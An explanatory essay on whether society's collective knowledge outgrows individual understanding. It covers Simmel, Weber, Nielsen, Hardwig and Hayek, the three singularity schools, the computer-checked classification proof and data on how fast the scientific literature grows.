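# Whether Collective Knowledge Outpaces Individual Understanding, and What That Implies for a Technological Singularity

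## The claim and what is meant by a singularity

The members of a modern society together know far more than any one of them can learn, and many writers hold that the difference keeps growing. In *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read (1958) illustrated how widely this knowledge is spread by tracing an ordinary pencil back to its materials: cedar from California and Oregon, graphite from Ceylon, clay from Mississippi, zinc and copper for the brass band, and an eraser containing Italian pumice and rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies. Read concluded that no single person knew how to make a pencil, although American factories made about 1.5 billion a year. The president of the pencil company, the miner and the chemist each contributed only a small part of the know-how.

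Read's list includes even the people who grew the loggers' coffee, which he admitted some readers would find extreme. But without such distant contributors on the list, someone making a pencil alone would still have to mine graphite, make brass, mix lacquer and know what to do with sulfur chloride. Read, a campaigner for free markets, wanted to show that all these people cooperate without anyone directing them, but the example doesn't depend on his politics.

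*Collective knowledge* (K) is everything known or usable in a society, whether people hold it in their heads or have put it into texts, tools, institutions or machines. *Individual understanding* (U) is what one person can explain and justify, which is much less than what that person can use, repeat or look up. Nearly everyone can write with a pencil, but few could say why pencil makers bake the lead at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit. *The gap* is the part of K that lies outside U.

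A gap of this kind can exist in two conditions. In the first, *distributed understanding*, nobody understands all of the work but someone understands each part, as with the pencil. Anyone who wants to know about a part can ask someone who understands it. In the second, a society uses things that lie outside everybody's U, such as a remedy that works for reasons no one has found.

### Simmel and Weber

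The idea is older than computers. In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the German sociologist Georg Simmel compared the culture of his day with that of a century before. Tools, transport, science and art had all become far more refined, but he thought people had not kept pace and in some ways had gone backwards. He called this accumulated culture "objective culture" and the share of it that a person makes their own "subjective culture". Factory workers ran machines whose design they could not understand. Even the best-informed people used terms that "pass from hand to hand like sealed containers", without unpacking the thought inside.

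Simmel imagined Newton's law of gravity surviving only in a book that no one knew. Society would still potentially possess the law, but it would have lost its cultural value because nobody's mind would develop through it. Less extreme cases are everywhere, so a society always holds more knowledge than its members take up. In a small and simple community, the members should take up nearly all of it. The gap widens as the group grows and, above all, as people divide their labour, because each specialist perfects one operation and accepts the rest from others. Simmel thought this applied to scientists too, since most of them must take over innumerable facts and methods as other people's intellectual property.

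In *The Metropolis and Mental Life*, Simmel (1903) thought the lag was getting worse. He described a "frightful difference in rate of growth" between the culture embodied in things and institutions and the culture of the individual. This is a stronger claim than the pencil example supports, because the example shows only that a gap exists at one moment, not whether it was smaller in 1800.

Simmel took no measurements and wrote that the decline of individual culture did not need to be shown in detail. The evidence offered is largely impressions, such as that conversation and letters had become more superficial since the late eighteenth century. Simmel's "culture" also included taste and character as well as knowledge, so a person could lag in this sense while understanding more physics than any ancestor. But Simmel also noted in *The Philosophy of Money* that knowledge reaches later learners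 in condensed form, so that at the higher stages of education each further step takes less effort and yields more. If that is right, the burden of learning need not grow as fast as the stock of knowledge.

Max Weber's *Science as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture first given in Munich in November 1917, uses the streetcar as an example. Unless they are physicists, passengers have no idea what sets the car in motion, and they don't need to know, because they can count on how it behaves and plan around it. Weber contrasted them with the "savage", in the vocabulary of the time, who knows incomparably more about the tools of daily life. Centuries of science had therefore not given ordinary people a better understanding of the conditions they lived under, but had spread the belief "that if one but wished one could learn it at any time."

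That belief concerns each thing taken singly. The passenger could learn about the motor, the brakes or the power station, but that doesn't mean the passenger could learn about everything, just as a reader who can finish any book in a library can't finish the whole library. Weber recognised this. In the lecture, he describes specialisation as a permanent condition in which only a strict specialist can hope for a really definitive achievement. He also takes from Tolstoy the idea that a civilised person catches only the most minute part of what intellectual life keeps producing.

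Weber's second example, which is quoted less often, was money. He bet that almost every economist in the hall would give a different explanation of why money buys more at some times than at others. He treated both examples as cases of people using what they do not understand, but only the streetcar is a clear case of distributed understanding. A passenger could learn how the streetcar works from engineers, who agree about motors, but nobody could simply go and learn the answer about money, because the economists disagreed.

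Neither writer predicted that progress would stop. Simmel worried about how the overgrowth of objective culture affected personality. Weber held that scientific progress goes on without end in principle, and asked what meaning a life spent on it could have when every result would be out of date in ten, twenty or fifty years. Others argued that the gap leads to some kind of barrier, often using the word "singularity".

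### Three meanings of "singularity"

A singularity here is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast or so deep that it breaks with earlier history. The definition is loose because people have meant different things by the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about advanced artificial intelligence, sorted the meanings in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

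*Accelerating change*, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the idea that technological change speeds up further technological change. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago, so people who expect the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate how much will change. The strong claim adds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

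The *event horizon* school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer sees nothing. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on them, through artificial intelligence or devices connected to the brain. The future would then differ in kind from the past. The strong claim, associated with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, is that predicting what a smarter mind would do requires a mind at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrated this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its moves could play chess at its level. On this view, the world after smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable.

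The third school expects an *intelligence explosion*, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which the improved minds can design the next improvement. The strong claim requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If that average, k, is 0.9, there is a feedback loop but no explosion, because the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to only 10 improvements. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements, and growth continues until it meets a physical limit.

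The core claims are broadly compatible, but the strong claims contradict each other, which was Yudkowsky's main complaint about people who blend them. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines and out to 2099. A believer in the event horizon has to reply that no such forecast is possible, while a believer in the explosion has to reply that progress would outpace the old curve as soon as machines did the designing.

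People still use the word "singularity" in several senses. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), explained the term as the point where AI can improve itself, which is the feedback loop of the third school. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also announced that the singularity had begun, in *Import AI 477* (2026), the text of an October lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. But he defined it as AI speeding up science and technology until people find it hard to keep up. A sharp rise in discoveries per year would support Clark's claim but not necessarily Altman's, because it could happen with human engineers still making every improvement to the machines. Clark also quoted Vinge on a point where "our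 models must be discarded", and then told the audience what to expect in the coming years. The strong event-horizon claim would rule out such predictions.

Of the three schools, only the event horizon school assumes a limit on human minds, and that limit differs from Simmel's. Simmel compared one person with a society of such people, while Vinge compares all of humanity with something smarter. Either gap could exist without the other. No single person could make the pencil even in a world without computers, and a superhuman machine could baffle a tiny community whose members all knew the same things. Anyone who argues from one gap to the other must therefore explain how the two are connected.

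### Three kinds of wall

People who think the gap between collective knowledge and individual understanding leads to trouble often speak of a wall. They too have meant several things by the word, and writers have used the gap to argue for each.

A *halt in progress* means that discovery slows or stops because minds are too few or too limited. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem described one such halt, an "information barrier" reached when science can no longer recruit enough people to absorb the information it produces. A *prediction limit* means that people cannot foresee what comes after a certain point. A *comprehension limit* means that progress continues, but people without enhanced minds cannot follow it, even afterwards.

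Any of these can occur without the others. Nobody in 1600 could have predicted Newton's physics, but schoolchildren now learn it, so people may later understand what they could not foresee. A halt might be predictable. A halt also conflicts with a comprehension limit, which supposes that something, presumably a machine, keeps making discoveries after people can no longer understand them.

The streetcar passenger has not reached a comprehension limit in this sense, because the passenger could learn how the motor works and plenty of other people already understand it. It would be a comprehension limit only if the specialists didn't understand the motor either and couldn't learn to through any course of study.

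### The argument in three steps

Stripped of its variations, the reasoning from the gap to a wall runs as follows.

1. Collective knowledge grows without a known bound.
2. One mind's capacity is roughly fixed.
3. So at some point people reach a wall.

In the first step, "without a known bound" means only that no limit is known, not that growth will continue for ever. Even the strong version of the intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky stated it, ends at physical limits. If growth continued but levelled off towards a ceiling, the gap would also remain finite, and might not become much larger than it is now.

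Common sense largely supports the second step. Clark opened the lecture with the credentials "I am a human being. There is one of me" and almost 40 years of experience. Lifetimes and working hours limit how much anyone can study, but the limit on understanding also depends on how much a person comes to understand per hour of study. Simmel's remark about condensed knowledge suggests that this rate can rise. Technology that improved the brain would raise the limit directly. So "roughly fixed" has to mean fixed for people without enhancement, and the argument lacks the unit of measurement this claim needs.

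Suppose the steps are true in their strongest form. Then the gap grows without limit, and any one person's share of the whole shrinks towards nothing. Whether discovery halts depends on a further premise about how much a single person must hold in mind to make the next advance. Call that amount R, and call the capacity of one mind C. Discovery by unaided people stops when R exceeds C for every advance still open to them. The steps imply that the collective stock, K, keeps growing while C stays fixed, but they imply nothing about R. If R rises along with K, the halt comes eventually. If people can keep R down by dividing the work, finding simpler theories or handing part of the job to machines, K can grow without limit. R has stayed low in pencil production, where no worker needs to know much to do one stage and the factories run well without anyone who knows the whole process.

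The other limits need their own premises. A comprehension limit requires that C be outgrown by the amount a person must hold in mind to follow a result after someone or something else has found it. That amount may be far less than it took to find the result. A prediction limit needs a reason why forecasts fail. In the event-horizon argument, the reason is the arrival of a mind smarter than the forecaster, but such a mind is not part of either of the first two steps.

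## What it means to understand something known only by a group

A student who works through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can understand all of it, including what the theorem means and why each step follows. Nobody understands all of pencil-making, but each part is understood by someone, so the understanding is distributed. In a third case, there is some part that nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works in the body. Until then, asking every doctor and chemist would not have produced the explanation.

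How we sort real examples into these cases depends on how much a person must grasp to count as understanding something, and it is easy to require too much. Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because a complete one would require knowing every variable and condition in a causal system. If understanding required a complete explanation, nobody would ever have understood anything, and every example would belong in the same case as aspirin.

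### Nielsen's argument

The physicist Michael Nielsen set a more useful standard, which is whether one person can understand the complete justification for a scientific fact. *Science beyond individual understanding* (Nielsen, 2008) argued that until quite recently this was possible for even the most complex facts, but that it had stopped being so. The essay's example from the earlier period is Edwin Hubble's discovery in the 1920s that the universe is expanding, which required an advanced telescope, equipment for analysing starlight and Einstein's special theory of relativity. Learning all of this in detail takes years, but a dedicated person like Hubble could do it.

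Many of the galaxy velocities in Hubble's 1929 paper came from another astronomer, Vesto Slipher. But Nielsen's claim is about the ideas behind the result, and one astronomer could learn all of them.

Nielsen contrasted Hubble's discovery with the classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians worked on the proof between 1955 and 1983, in roughly 500 journal articles. Others later found many small gaps and at least one serious one, which took about 1,300 more pages to repair. Mathematicians were working on a simplified proof, but Nielsen expected even that to be beyond any single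 person.

The other modern example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where physicists were about to look for the Higgs particle. Understanding a result from the collider requires knowledge of particle physics, the engineering of the accelerator and its detectors, and complex algorithms and statistics. Nielsen predicted that if physicists found the Higgs, nobody would be able to say "I understand how we discovered this" as Hubble could. Instead, a large group would collectively claim to understand the pieces and how they fit together. Two collaborations, each with thousands of members, announced the discovery in 2012.

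The argument depends on two clarifications that Nielsen added. One is the distinction between what a fact means and what justifies it. Many people have done the several years of work needed to understand what the Higgs particle is, but no individual has the full justification for believing that it exists.

The other clarification separates deep ideas from rote detail. Nobody has memorised the human genome, but some people deeply understand every technique used to determine it, so Nielsen counted the genome as within individual understanding. Nielsen treated the computer's part in proving the four-colour theorem the same way, since the computer only checked a long list of cases. The collider and the classification are different because each involves too many deep ideas for one person to master.

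This last claim is the weakest point, because Nielsen gave no count of the ideas and no estimate of how many a person can master. The number of ideas needed can also change. *Finite Groups, Fusion Systems and Applications* (Capdeboscq, Henke and Liebeck, 2025) reports on a programme to find a new proof of part of the classification, using a theory that began in topology and another branch of algebra. If a new theory replaces several old arguments with one, a single person could come closer to mastering the proof.

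Nielsen expected such cases to become much more common as scientists collaborated online and as computers began to supply insights as well as do rote work. Some discoveries might then be understood only by a group together with its machines. Nielsen's main worry was reliability, because peer review works less well when no one person understands the experiment fully enough to explain to another scientist what was done.

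### Where the classification proof stands now

That worry was justified for the classification. On 26 October 2026 a startup called Axiom released the first complete computer-checked proof, written for the proof checker Lean. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Most of the errors found in the published proof were minor, such as misprints and dropped assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were serious enough to need resolving.

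The most substantial gap was in a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (虎嗅网 [Huxiu], 2026), an argument that the mathematician Walter published in 1986 relied on a claim that is false for one group, PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to fill the gap with a new theorem that builds on a 1976 theory of Solomon's. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) otherwise follows the original proof.

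For forty years, anyone who asked why this step held could have been sent to an argument that didn't work. The theorem was true, so mathematicians who used it could not have detected the error from their results. People can easily assume that a group understands something collectively, but confirming it is hard because every part has to be checked.

It also means checking that the parts fit together, because two specialists can each understand their own paper perfectly while nobody notices that the papers use a word differently. By August 2026, a team centred on Tsinghua University had computer-checked four of the theorems that lead to the classification. Han Yangmei (韩扬眉, 2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the original papers differed in their notation, definitions and unstated assumptions, and that the team had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic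 sources.

Nobody will read the new version from end to end, which would take about four years at one line a second for eight hours a day. But by Nielsen's standard, much of that length is rote detail, and the main ideas are still in papers that people wrote. So the computer check alone doesn't put the classification beyond human understanding.

Checking the proof by machine has changed what people need to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, explains that the formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to none of the infinite families on the list. The blogger had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considered the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.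 In Nielsen's essay, individuals could manage the meaning of a result but not its justification. Here a machine has checked the justification, but people still have to read the definitions to see what the theorem means.

### Hardwig on knowing through other people

For most of the classification's history, mathematicians relied on each other instead. Remmert and Waldecker's history of the proof, *Big mathematics* (2026), covers the roles of trust and consensus. The philosopher John Hardwig had already asked whether such trust can amount to knowledge.

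Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts with a list of things he believes without the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Suppose A has good evidence for a proposition p, and B has none but has good reasons to think that A does. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe p, even if B could not carry out A's inquiry, judge its quality or follow the reasoning.

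B's reasons are evidence that A knows the subject, not evidence for p. If A has measured something, the case for the result gets no stronger when B hears about the measurement. A chain of appeals to what others know must end with someone who has the actual evidence, because people can't establish a fact just by citing each other.

Hardwig's main argument for calling B rational is that the alternative is absurd. In any complex culture, no one could learn everything known that bears on their beliefs. If only first-hand evidence made beliefs rational, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

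Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reports an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator that measured short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charm. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Hardwig says that many people listed on such a paper will not know how a given number in it was obtained. None of the 99 could have done the theoretical work that the result might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither the 99 nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

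### Whether the knower is the person or the group

Hardwig reduced such cases to a chain of five people. A knows one fact, m, and B knows another, n. C accepts m on A's word and works out o from it. D accepts n on B's word and o on C's, and works out p from them. E accepts p on D's word. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for p, which raises the question of whether anyone knows it.

Real chains are much longer. According to Han, the longest chain of dependent statements behind the four theorems that the Tsinghua team checked had 458 levels.

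Hardwig thought that if p isn't known, then most cooperative research doesn't produce knowledge. He saw two other answers and didn't choose between them. Either D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know, or the community of five knows p although none of its members does. If the second answer is right, E may say "we know that p" but not "I know that p". The second answer keeps the old idea that a knower must understand and have evidence, but gives up the assumption that the knower is a person.

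In *Group agency and epistemic dependency*, Aaron Dewitt (2012) uses a theory of group agents by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit to argue that people can attribute a belief to a group without denying it to individuals. An individual can rely on the group as a source, much as B relies on A, so E could say both "we know" and "I know".

Another objection to the vicarious answer is that accepting Hardwig's thesis uncritically may open a gap between knowledge and understanding, as Shevchenko (2024) warns in *On epistemic dependence*. Hardwig's own example shows how wide the gap could be. A leading physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle, and he confirms the physicist's credentials, but he has no idea what a quark is. Even if he now knows the fact, he couldn't explain or justify it, so it adds nothing to his individual understanding. Hardwig's argument can show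 that accepting this gap is reasonable, but it doesn't narrow the gap.

Laypeople must also choose whom to trust, and Hardwig admits that they can check an expert only by asking other experts, which extends the dependence. They may refuse to defer if they have grounds to think an expert is biased or lying, and when experts disagree they may have to suspend judgement. He also grants that B can have good reasons to trust A when A's own reasons are bad. Mathematicians who trusted the 1986 argument were in this position. Their trust was reasonable and their conclusion was true, but if knowing a theorem second-hand requires that someone at the end of the chain has a sound proof, they did not know it through that argument.

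Whichever answer is right, a group doesn't arrive at p just because one member knows m and another knows n. Someone has to combine the results. In Hardwig's chain that person is D, who needs only n, o and the step from those two to p, and can ignore m. Researchers can therefore keep building on a stock of knowledge that none of them could learn in full, as long as each new step needs only a few results from other people.

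### Hayek on prices

The economist Friedrich Hayek had described a similar economy of knowledge in markets forty years earlier. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central planning on the grounds that much of the knowledge an economy uses concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half-empty. In Hayek's view, this knowledge exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in many people's heads, and a central office can't collect it as statistics because statistics leave out the details that matter.

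Hayek used tin as an example. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and tens of thousands of users start to save tin or switch to substitutes, although perhaps only a handful of people know the cause. The others only need to know that tin has become scarcer relative to other things, which they can tell from the price. They don't need to know whether supply fell or demand rose.

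Prices therefore work somewhat like the results that D takes from B and C, but D could in principle trace a result back to its evidence. Someone buying tin usually can't trace the price, because the people whose decisions moved it are scattered and mostly unknown to one another. The knowledge is distributed, since someone knows each fact behind the price, but nobody understands how the facts combined to produce it. Nielsen made the same point about the price of bread, and added that when traders are wrong in systematic ways, their misunderstandings accumulate in the market until it crashes.

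Hayek conceded that the adjustments are never perfect, and his argument against planning has critics, including Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who wrote a direct reply. But the tin example doesn't depend on who is right about planning. A more important limit is that Hayek was writing about the use of knowledge, and mostly not about scientific knowledge. A higher price can lead a manufacturer to use less tin without explaining why a tin alloy cracks. For scientific knowledge of that kind, Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed.

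### How people misjudge what they understand

Experiments suggest that people are poor judges of their own understanding, which makes it harder to decide whether somebody understands a part. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a set of studies on what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do.

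*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Then they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. In *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview with Cook, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman recalled that initial ratings averaged around the middle of the scale. Ratings fell after people tried to explain. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

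*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) replicated the effect for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Its cause is less clear. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked to rate their understanding of how a device works may partly be rating how well they can operate it. Someone who says they understand a zipper may mean that they can do up a coat. Training participants on the rating scale should reduce this confusion but may not remove it.

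*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) describes three preregistered experiments in which people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, then said they knew less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Some of the drop in self-ratings in the original studies may therefore be a general loss of confidence, so its size is a poor measure of how much people had overrated their understanding of zippers in particular.

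Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that scientists may also confuse the two. If they do, having specialists explain their own part to someone who can find mistakes is a better test of distributed understanding than asking them whether they understand it.

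Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested whether people also feel they understand something better when others understand it. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports their four online experiments. Participants read short descriptions of invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, with no explanation of how they worked. In the first experiment, 69 people rated their own understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.42 when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they read that scientists did not.

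The second experiment, with 106 people, added a condition in which scientists understood the phenomenon but the government kept their explanation secret. Ratings averaged 1.93 when the scientists' knowledge was available, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when scientists had no explanation. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (Sloman and Rabb, 2016) concluded that the effect occurs only when people seem to have access to the explanation. Similarly, Weber's passenger feels at home with the streetcar partly because he believes he could find out how it works.

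The other experiments tested less interesting explanations for the effect. With 244 people, it persisted whether the text called the phenomena simple or complex, which counts against the idea that participants were rating how understandable the phenomena were or were embarrassed to admit ignorance. With 257 people, it persisted when participants were reminded that a description is not an explanation (2.10 against 1.90). Fullerton, Sloman and Chan later found the predicted result in China (*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*), though Sloman had also worked on the earlier experiments.

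The effect is small. In the three experiments with reported averages, the differences between understood and unexplained phenomena were 0.63, 0.30 and 0.20 points, and every average was near the bottom of the scale. Most participants could tell that they did not understand the glowing rock, but they felt slightly less ignorant when somebody else understood it.

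## How fast knowledge grows compared with what one person can learn

Simmel and many later writers held that knowledge outpaces the individual. This can mean that the amount a person doesn't know keeps growing, that the share of all knowledge one person can master falls, or that R rises, so that a person has to learn more before adding anything new. People often switch between these claims, but they need very different amounts of evidence.

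Suppose a society has 1,000 books and one person can master 100 of them. The gap is 900 books and the person's share is 10%. If the society adds one book a year, after a century the gap is 1,000 books and the share is about 9%. As long as one person's capacity (C) stays fixed, any growth in collective knowledge (K) widens the gap (K − C) and lowers the share (C/K), so establishing either trend requires no data on the speed of science.

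If people also learn to master more, the gap between what is known and what one person can master can widen even as that person's share of the total rises. If the library doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 books while the number one person can master grows from 100 to 300, the gap widens from 900 to 1,700 books, but the share rises from 10% to 15%. The share falls only when knowledge grows by a larger percentage than individual capacity does.

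This arithmetic doesn't determine R. As the library grows, a newcomer might need the same 100 books, a better set of 80, or 150. Estimating R requires looking at what researchers learn before they contribute, as Benjamin Jones did with data on training and teams.

### Growth of the literature

Nobody has a unit for knowledge, so most people who try to measure its growth count papers. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made this method famous in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He estimated that science doubled every 10 years by counts that included nearly everything, and every 15 years by more selective counts. He thought the growth was exponential, meaning the amount added each year was proportional to the amount already there.

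Price also argued that this growth couldn't last. In a passage quoted in *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026), he noted that scientists and engineers already made up a couple of percent of the American labour force. Another hundredfold increase would mean two scientists for every person and dog in the country. He put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away, which fits his figures, because a hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, or roughly 66 to 100 years. Price expected growth to follow an S-shaped curve instead, fast at first and then slowing towards a ceiling. Lem used growth curves in much the same way to argue for the information barrier. But the limit in Price's argument was the supply of people and money, which would apply even if every scientist could learn everything.

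The best long-run estimate comes from *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), which combined four large databases of publications up to 2018. The cumulative number of publications grew by 4.10% a year on average. A quantity that grows at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so at that rate, the total doubles every 17.3 years. The rate varied a good deal between periods, and the last column below shows what each rate would mean over a 40-year career.

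| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years | 3.1-fold |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years | 9-fold |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years | 4.4-fold |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years | 7.3-fold |
| Whole period | 4.10% | 17.3 years | 5-fold |

At the average growth rate, four out of every five papers that exist when a researcher retires were published after that researcher started work. A researcher who knew 1% of the literature at the start, and could never know more than that many papers at once, would know 0.2% of it at the end.

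The nineteenth-century figure is the surprising one. In proportion, the literature grew faster for Darwin's generation than for today's, although the number of papers was tiny by comparison. So if a shrinking share were enough to bring discovery to a halt, the danger should have been greater then. (The early figures are also the shakiest, since only one of the four databases goes back to the seventeenth century and the team had to estimate the missing years for the others.)

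Bornmann and colleagues also tested Price's S-curve. For all publications together, a plain exponential fitted better. In the physical and technical sciences, the S-curve fitted slightly better than a single exponential, but models that let the growth rate change between periods fitted much better than either. These results don't rule out a later ceiling, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it nears its ceiling.

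More recent figures show no ceiling on papers yet. According to Tijssen and colleagues, annual output grew by 5.5% a year between 2000 and 2021, which roughly tripled it. The number of university researchers in the 47 countries they studied only doubled, so papers per researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3, though this rise levelled off after 2015. The higher output per researcher has partly offset Price's limit on the number of people, and could reflect better working methods or smaller papers.

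Growth has been much faster on arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before peer review, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, nearly one a minute. Someone who read ten every day that month would have read 0.7% of them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The same reader would have covered 3% in 2016 and 1.5% in 2024. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then about two years to double again.

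These numbers describe the share of the literature one person can read, and they are easy to overinterpret. Nobody has to read all of arXiv to do research, and someone who works on black holes can safely ignore nearly all the papers on machine translation.

### Whether papers measure knowledge

The people who run arXiv doubt that the recent surge in submissions is mostly knowledge. From 1 October 2026 they limited every author to two new submissions a month, which Boboris called a stopgap while they work out what is reasonable for authors who use AI. The journalist Gault (2026) reported that they complained about "thin papers of narrow scope", "salami" papers that slice one study into several, and a marked increase in dense papers written by AI. Submissions still reached a record in October despite the cap, but October has one more day than September, and the daily rate was only about 1%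 higher.

The biologist Avasthi (2026) objected that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to how much time volunteer moderators have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. With AI tools and automated laboratories, a researcher can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. This may well be true of some papers, and arXiv's complaint may be true of others. The number of submissions doesn't show how much of the increase is new knowledge.

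Even before AI, it was unclear whether more papers meant more knowledge anyone could act on. Bornmann and colleagues listed this among the limits of their study, because researchers can split their work into the smallest publishable pieces.

Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, tried to measure the range of subjects in a field separately from the number of papers. Milojević counted the different phrases in batches of paper titles, each batch containing 10,000 phrases from roughly 3,000 papers. "Mass", "energy" and "mass-energy equivalence" would count as three concepts. A batch of papers on the same few topics scores low. Because every batch is the same size, publishing more papers doesn't by itself raise a field's score.

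Milojević applied this to about 20 million papers in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, going back between 67 and 125 years. The number of papers published each year had grown a hundredfold to a thousandfold, but the range of concepts had grown only by "a factor of few", and its growth was closer to linear than exponential. During the Second World War, the output of American physics journals fell to a fifth of its previous level, but the range of subjects did not narrow. In the 1970s, their output was flat while the range of concepts grew faster than at any other time.

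This makes a large difference to the share of K that one person can know. If K had grown threefold in a century, a person of fixed capacity would know a third of the earlier share, instead of a hundredth or a thousandth. Better teaching might make up for a threefold increase, but it is hard to imagine it making up for a thousandfold one.

But I, the phrase count, isn't K either.

It measures the variety within a batch of fixed size, not the running total of everything found so far. Physicists in 2000 could publish under titles no more varied than those of 1950 and still know far more about each topic, so K can grow while I stays flat. Milojević warned against equating the number of concepts with knowledge, but was also reassured that textbooks and degree courses have not grown exponentially. That comparison is weak because a textbook has to fit into a student's term, so its length depends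 more on C than on K.

*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) counted 9.9 million different concepts that software had extracted from the titles and abstracts of 163.9 million publications. Someone who learned one a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 56 years to learn them all. This is a total at one date, so it doesn't show how fast the number of concepts is growing.

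*Beyond Pairwise Distance* (2026) shows how much the measured growth of knowledge can depend on the vocabulary used to describe it. In 27.4 million biomedical papers from 1900 to 2020, nearly all the subject terms attached to papers after 1945 had already appeared on earlier ones. This is largely because indexers used a standard list that rarely gained entirely new terms, so it doesn't show that biomedicine almost stopped acquiring concepts. *MATCH* (2026) describes a way to tag millions of papers with much finer concepts, which could help people track new areas of study, but it leaves the indicators to later work.

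### What happens to readers in crowded fields

Even when papers contain new ideas, other researchers have to notice them. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that too many papers can slow a field down, because overloaded readers fall back on work they already know and new ideas arrive too quickly for any one of them to get enough attention to spread. They tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

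In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of leading papers also changed less in larger fields. Across all fields, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

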